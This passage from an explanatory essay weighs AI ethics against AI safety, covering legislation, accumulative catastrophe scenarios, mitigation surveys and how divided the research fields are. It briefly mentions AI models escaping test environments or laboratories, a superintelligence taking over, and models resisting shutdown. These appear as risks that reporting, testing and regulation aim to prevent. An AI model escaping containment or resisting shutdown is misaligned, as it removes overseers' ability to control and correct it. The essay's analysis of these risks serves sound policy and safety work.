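Governments paid attention to both kinds of risk in 2023. Grunewald noted that Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and that members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit fits the hypothesis better, since three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said they wanted an international meeting to deal with global dangers, and that other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation.

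Legislators have done much more since then. The table groups some of the best-known American measures of 2025 and 2026 by the main harm each addresses.

| Measure | Stage | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Federal law, May 2025 | Present: intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes |
| SB 53 | California law, September 2025 | Remote: catastrophes involving the most capable models |
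| SB 243 | California law, October 2025 | Present: companion chatbots that endanger children and suicidal users |
| RAISE Act | New York law, December 2025 | Remote: severe harm from the most capable models |
| Data centre electricity bill | Approved by the House, September 2026 | Present: the cost of new power supplies |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill, December 2026 | Remote: dangerous advanced models |
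| MONITOR Act | Bill, December 2026 | Remote: dangerous advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Mainly remote, but with liability for harm to third parties |

Newsom signed the two California laws two weeks apart, so working on one kind of risk didn't prevent the state from acting on the other. The only federal law in the table concerns a present harm. But the table includes only some laws and can't show which others were never written because people were working on something else.

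Congress is a better place to look for crowding out, because it passes so few bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor by mid-September 2026, so bills on every kind of harm were still waiting. Any crowding out will be easier to see when party leaders have time for only one of them. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, describe a fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through a bill of their own choosing after the November elections.

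The three federal proposals of December 2026 are almost entirely about the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of it would take 18 months to take effect. A critic could fairly point out that none of the three bills would have helped Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man jailed in Kentucky after a face-recognition match.

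A federal law on remote risks could also directly weaken protections against present harms by overriding state laws. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), one aim of the original FRONTIER Act was to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". If Congress overrode state laws broadly, states might lose rules on chatbots and hiring software in exchange for audits of a few large companies. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, so this danger has lessened for now.

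The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on time, while legislators postponed those for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare. The European Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Business lobbying for lighter rules is a more likely cause than fear of superintelligence, so the delay doesn't clearly support the critics.

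### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

Some good evidence supports Gebru's claim about self-regulation. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that on 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. On this account, Anthropic was promoting rules that suited its business, although it warns about AI more loudly than any other company.

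But many of the people who fear extinction opposed the companies on this point. Hashim reports that AI safety advocates widely criticised Anthropic's draft. In September, a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media had asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which partly addresses Gebru's complaint about escaping liability. So people can use fear of extinction to justify either weak or strict rules, and that fear isn't needed to explain why the companies prefer weak ones.

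The claim that AI companies profit from warnings of doom is harder to check. Some investors plausibly take a warning that AI could end the world as a sign that it could make them rich. Aircraft makers, by contrast, don't advertise how deadly their products could be. Gebru told Duran both that the companies were amplifying the threat ahead of their share offerings and that they were now using it as an excuse not to hold them. Both could be true at different times, but a theory that fits whether or not the companies sell shares is difficult to test. Even if the warnings do make money for AI companies, that doesn't make them false.

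Companies can also emphasise present harms to serve their business interests. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta would have faced extra rules if governments had acted on those predictions. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its business interests has the same reason to be suspicious of Clegg's reassurance.

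### Do present harms crowd out remote ones?

If attention is scarce, concern about present harms could also take attention away from remote risks. Newsom's 2024 veto of a California bill on catastrophic AI risks may be an example. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as disruptive. This argument gave him a respectable reason to reject the bill, but he also worried about the burden on California's companies, so it is hard to say how much the argument influenced him.

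Some people in AI safety complain that American officials came to associate the word "safety" with arguments about bias, and became less willing to listen to warnings about catastrophe. Others worry that a government will fix a visible fault, such as a chatbot's racist answers, and then assume that it has dealt with AI. Neither group offers much evidence. Hoes and Gilardi's data are public, and one of their groups read only headlines about immediate risks, so anyone could check whether those headlines made people less concerned about existential risks.

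### What data would settle the question?

Each version of the hypothesis needs its own test.

| Version | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | How people divide a fixed budget between AI problems after months of extinction stories | They give less to present harms than a group that read other AI news |
| News coverage | Weekly numbers of stories about each kind of risk | Fewer stories about present harms after a sudden scare than in similar weeks without one |
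| Money | Donors' yearly grants, and what they would have funded instead | Safety grants replace grants for AI ethics, not for health or other causes |
| Talent | Career moves and the other jobs people considered | Many safety researchers would otherwise have worked on present harms |
| Legislation | Committee time, staff time and the fate of each bill | Bills on present harms stall when a bill on advanced AI moves forward |
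| Corporate interest | Investment, lobbying records and successive drafts of laws | Warnings are followed by more investment or weaker rules, after allowing for new products and other news |

Most of these tests require a sudden change unrelated to present harms. Coxon's resignation is a promising one, because nobody timed it to coincide with events such as a wrongful arrest or a vote on deepfakes. Researchers could compare what newspapers printed and what committees discussed in the weeks before and after it. The public experiments can be run without such an event.

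Even perfect data would not settle the whole disagreement, because "distraction" implies that attention has gone to the wrong place. Moving some lawmakers from deepfakes to superintelligence could be sensible if the chance of catastrophe is as high as Hubinger's 10 percent, but if it is one in a billion, any time spent on it is wasted, even if no other AI problem suffers. Grunewald ended his review by saying that he no longer thought the distraction argument very important. He thought both sides would do better to argue about how large the risks are, since agreeing on that would resolve most of the dispute.

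## Can the same measures reduce both kinds of risk?

Legislators would not have to choose between deepfakes and superintelligence if one law could deal with both. Whether such a law is possible depends partly on how an AI catastrophe would come about. If it grew out of harms that AI already causes, reducing those harms would also help prevent it.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence taking over. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since each car journey adds very little carbon dioxide but billions of them change the climate.

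Small harms from AI could add up to a large one. Suppose three things stop a blackout from becoming a disaster: engineers restore the power, banks keep working, and people follow official instructions. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all three fail in 1 of every 1,000 blackouts on average. If harms from AI raise each chance to 30 percent, all three fail in 27 of every 1,000. Tripling each safeguard's chance of failure therefore makes a disaster 27 times as likely.

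Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. By then, convincing fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over insecure household devices, such as refrigerators, and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people no longer say what they think. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets unstable.

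Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. People have become so distrustful and divided that nobody can restore order, and hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Evidence supports some of these links. Kasirzadeh cites the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and activists in Poland, and research in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including interviews, on how surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Failures spread through power grids, as they did in North America and Europe in 2003. OpenAI's tests of Astra in 2026 showed that AI can attack well-defended computers. But the 40 percent figure for lost jobs and the simultaneous attack on three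 continents are assumptions.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that humanity would never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but gives no probabilities for the steps and accepts that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations.

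Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced their cash reserves. For a long time this seemed harmless, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. That borrowing prevented the small failures that might have led to stricter rules, so the system seemed sound until it was close to breaking. An AI catastrophe could likewise happen without a smaller accident first to warn people.

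Central banks run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks governments need similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI. They might, for example, work out what would happen if hospitals lost their AI tools on the day the telephone network failed.

Vredenburgh also points out that a cautious rule may fail if officials apply it to one system at a time. If each of 1,000 new AI systems has an independent 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster, an official could reasonably approve each one. But the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 9.5 percent, a risk hardly anyone would approve.

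### Current AI as a risk factor

AI could also contribute to catastrophes that have other causes. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may not cause an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or makes people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries to develop or use more dangerous weapons even if the war itself didn't threaten humanity's survival.

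Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways in which current AI might be a risk factor:

- Nuclear war: competition over AI could increase tension between nuclear powers and make a first strike more likely.
- Pandemics: the software that chooses what people see on social media could spread false claims about a disease, so that fewer people accept vaccines or quarantine.
- Climate change: the same software could spread false claims about the climate, and political division could make it harder to pass laws.
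- Advanced AI: companies or countries in a race could skip safety work, and might still be doing so when they build much more capable systems.

They also worry that AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

The pandemic example has the most direct evidence, since conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely on social media during COVID-19. How much the software contributed is less clear, because people also spread rumours without it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their account as a hypothesis and don't measure any of the effects. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so they can't say whether current AI makes catastrophe more or less likely overall. The same technology might also help people design vaccines, for example.

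### Would curbing ordinary recklessness be enough?

Some sceptics go further and argue that preventing ordinary failures would make special work on superintelligence largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people design, use or regulate it badly, through ignorance, carelessness or malice. On this view, reducing these failings would reduce the danger, and people already have good reason to do so because the failings cause harm today. The sceptics conclude that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

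The argument has some force. A company that rushes out a chatbot to beat a rival may harm a vulnerable teenager this year, and the same habit could lead it to release something far more dangerous later. A regulator that stopped the company from rushing would help reduce both risks.

But Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may still need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. A safety inspector who had never considered how a nuclear reactor might melt down wouldn't know which valves to check.

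The claim that every AI catastrophe requires human failings is also doubtful. Several research teams might each work responsibly and still produce something dangerous when their results are combined. A defender of the claim could count the failure to foresee the combination as a human failing. But by that definition, every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the advice to reduce them is too general to act on.

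People may also be unable to reduce their failings enough, and with a superintelligence they might have only one chance to get things right. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading experts like Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that some of them must be fundamentally wrong. This is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on people becoming wiser. Still, Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people reduced familiar human failings, and some practical measures do reduce them.

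### Measures that serve both aims

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, who rated 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. They judged each measure against four risks: disruption of critical services such as power grids, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and threats to public health and safety such as biological or nuclear weapons. The table shows eight measures that did well against all four.

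| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, from the lowest-rated risk to the highest |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees and similar internal controls | 59–79% |
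| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Limits on risk, set by an outside body, that halt development | 51–78% |

These are opinions about ideal versions of each measure, because Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required it, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Only a quarter of the people they invited completed the survey, and fewer than one in twelve respondents worked in industry. The four risks did not include loss of control, so the results give only indirect support for using these measures against it.

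Incident reporting is the clearest example of a measure that could reduce both kinds of risk. If police forces had to report every wrongful arrest that involved face recognition, a department could learn from other departments' mistakes before it jailed someone like Alain Vizcay Osorio. AI companies could also check their own systems for the same fault if their competitors had to report every escape from a test environment. Several experts wanted reports to include near misses, and many compared the idea to reporting systems in aviation.

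Whether a reporting system helps with both kinds of risk depends on which reports it accepts. A system that accepts only reports of mass death or billion-dollar losses would never record a wrongful arrest. If it accepts everything, a report of an escaped AI agent could get lost among thousands of complaints about rude chatbots. One expert warned about this kind of overload.

Independent testing also helps with both kinds of risk, but each needs its own tests. An auditor can use the same legal right of access to check whether a model favours male job applicants and whether it can help someone make a weapon, but will learn little about one problem by testing for the other. Some experts doubted that audits would catch bias or harms that develop slowly. An audit of a model before its release could not have found the all-or-nothing repayment rule that ruined Dutch families.

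Liability wasn't among the 27 measures, but several experts suggested making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent any harm a court could trace to it, but that reason is much weaker for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the danger, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion of expected damage. Nobody could sue after an extinction. Liability therefore works best against present harms, unless the law also requires insurance or penalises near misses.

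### Measures that serve one aim

Some measures reduce only one kind of risk. A right to appeal to an official who can overrule the software would have helped the Dutch parents, but it wouldn't stop a model from escaping a laboratory. Testing whether a model resists being switched off may help prevent a loss of control, without helping anyone whose benefits have stopped.

Emergency drills also help mainly with one kind of risk. Experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues generally thought that drills work for fast-moving dangers and are less useful for bias or slow damage to democracy. A company can rehearse its response to a sudden event, such as the theft of a model, much more easily than its response to ten years of slightly unfair hiring decisions.

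If Kasirzadeh is right about accumulative risk, some measures that seem to help only with present harms also reduce remote risks. A family that gets its money back quickly may keep trusting the government, and that trust could matter in a later crisis. But by the same reasoning, almost any good policy would count as protection against extinction, including better schools and shorter hospital queues. Someone who wants to spend safety money on appeals should therefore show that appeals strengthen trust enough to make a difference in such a crisis.

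### Measures that conflict

Open release can reduce one kind of risk while increasing the other. It means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and change the model. Outside researchers can then examine it for bias, and users depend less on a few large companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote researchers who call open models "likely essential" for protecting people when a company changes its strategy. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and a criminal can remove its safeguards. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking functions to selected users, which it could not have done if it had released the weights.

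The conflict is more serious for some models than for others. Hardly anyone could cause a disaster with a small translation program, so there is little reason to keep it closed. For a model that can break into hospital computer systems, one compromise is for the company to run it on its own servers for a few users at first, and to publish the weights only if the model proves safe. Companies could also let selected researchers check the model for bias. This would provide some of the scrutiny that publishing the weights would allow, but it wouldn't help a small business in Nairobi that can't afford the company's prices.

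Safeguards can conflict with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They recommend systematic research on such conflicts and on who suffers from them.

Worthwhile measures can still compete for staff time. Suppose a regulator has 50 inspectors checking welfare, hiring and police software and another 50 checking advanced models. After a frightening incident, the director moves 20 inspectors from the first group to the second. If every inspector does the same number of checks, checks of welfare, hiring and police software fall by 40 percent, and some families wait longer for someone to find a mistake.

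Sharing work can reduce this conflict. If the two teams each use 15 people to run their own incident reporting systems, and a joint system needs only 20, combining them frees ten people. The director then needs to take only ten inspectors from ordinary software instead of 20. But inspectors are not interchangeable, since someone who understands benefits law may know nothing about hacking. Kasirzadeh would divide the work by type of risk, with central oversight of advanced AI and a network of separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find.

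### How divided is the research?

People have to design measures that address both kinds of risk, but 83 percent of the collaborations that Roytburg and Miller studied stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that belonged to neither field, which left 6,442. They classified papers with keywords from only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed.

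Roytburg and Miller's method makes the division between the two fields harder to interpret. They labelled each author based on their papers and analysed only people with at least two. They classed 51 percent as mixed, which doesn't fit a complete split between the fields. But a single keyword can make a paper mixed, so many of these authors may have had little real contact with the other field.

Roytburg and Miller also found evidence of a gap between safety and ethics researchers in their chains of co-authors. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels were shuffled at random. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the two fields, but this is weaker evidence of a gap because the figure was still about 53 percent with shuffled labels.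 Most of that concentration therefore comes from some researchers having a great many co-authors.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than their co-authorship. They counted all 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences as AI ethics. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A paper's label therefore depended on its source, and a safety paper presented at an ethics conference would count as ethics.

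A language model then scored each paper separately on engaging with the other field and on combining the two. It classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged, meaning they scored low on both. A paper that mentioned the other field only in passing still counted as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later agreement isn't an independent check.

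AI safety and AI ethics researchers often work on the same problems, even when they don't engage with each other. Both fields study how to make AI systems easier to understand, how to measure them properly, and how to make up for weak governance. Both also try to teach AI systems human values, though ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose values those should be.

### Should the two fields join?

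The case for joining the two fields rests largely on these shared problems, since researchers who never read each other's work may solve the same problem twice. Roytburg and Miller suggest that ethics researchers could audit models for bias using safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of a model. Safety researchers could learn from ethics researchers how to involve the public in deciding which values a model should follow. Roytburg and Miller also propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. A developer then couldn't improve one result by quietly making the other worse.

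There are also good reasons to keep the fields separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that independent groups can try different ideas without compromising on a single approach. Researchers who avoid the quarrel can continue their technical work and may protect their funding from political fights. Open conflict can also force people to defend their assumptions about what counts as evidence and who counts as an expert. A merged field might hide real disagreements about values, or be run mostly by whichever side had more money.

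The two research communities can get most of the benefits of merging while staying separate. Auditors who look for bias and auditors who look for dangerous abilities can share a legal right of access and a database of incidents, even if they disagree about whether superintelligence is likely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise argue for working together on particular problems, and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should merge.

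Both fields are needed to study how AI systems might fail together, as they do in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Testing one model at a time can't detect such failures. If ten companies build their hiring programs on the same model, the programs might all reject the same applicants, and a flaw in that model could also let an attacker into all ten companies at once. Of the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not class as disengaged, only six dealt with failures of this kind.
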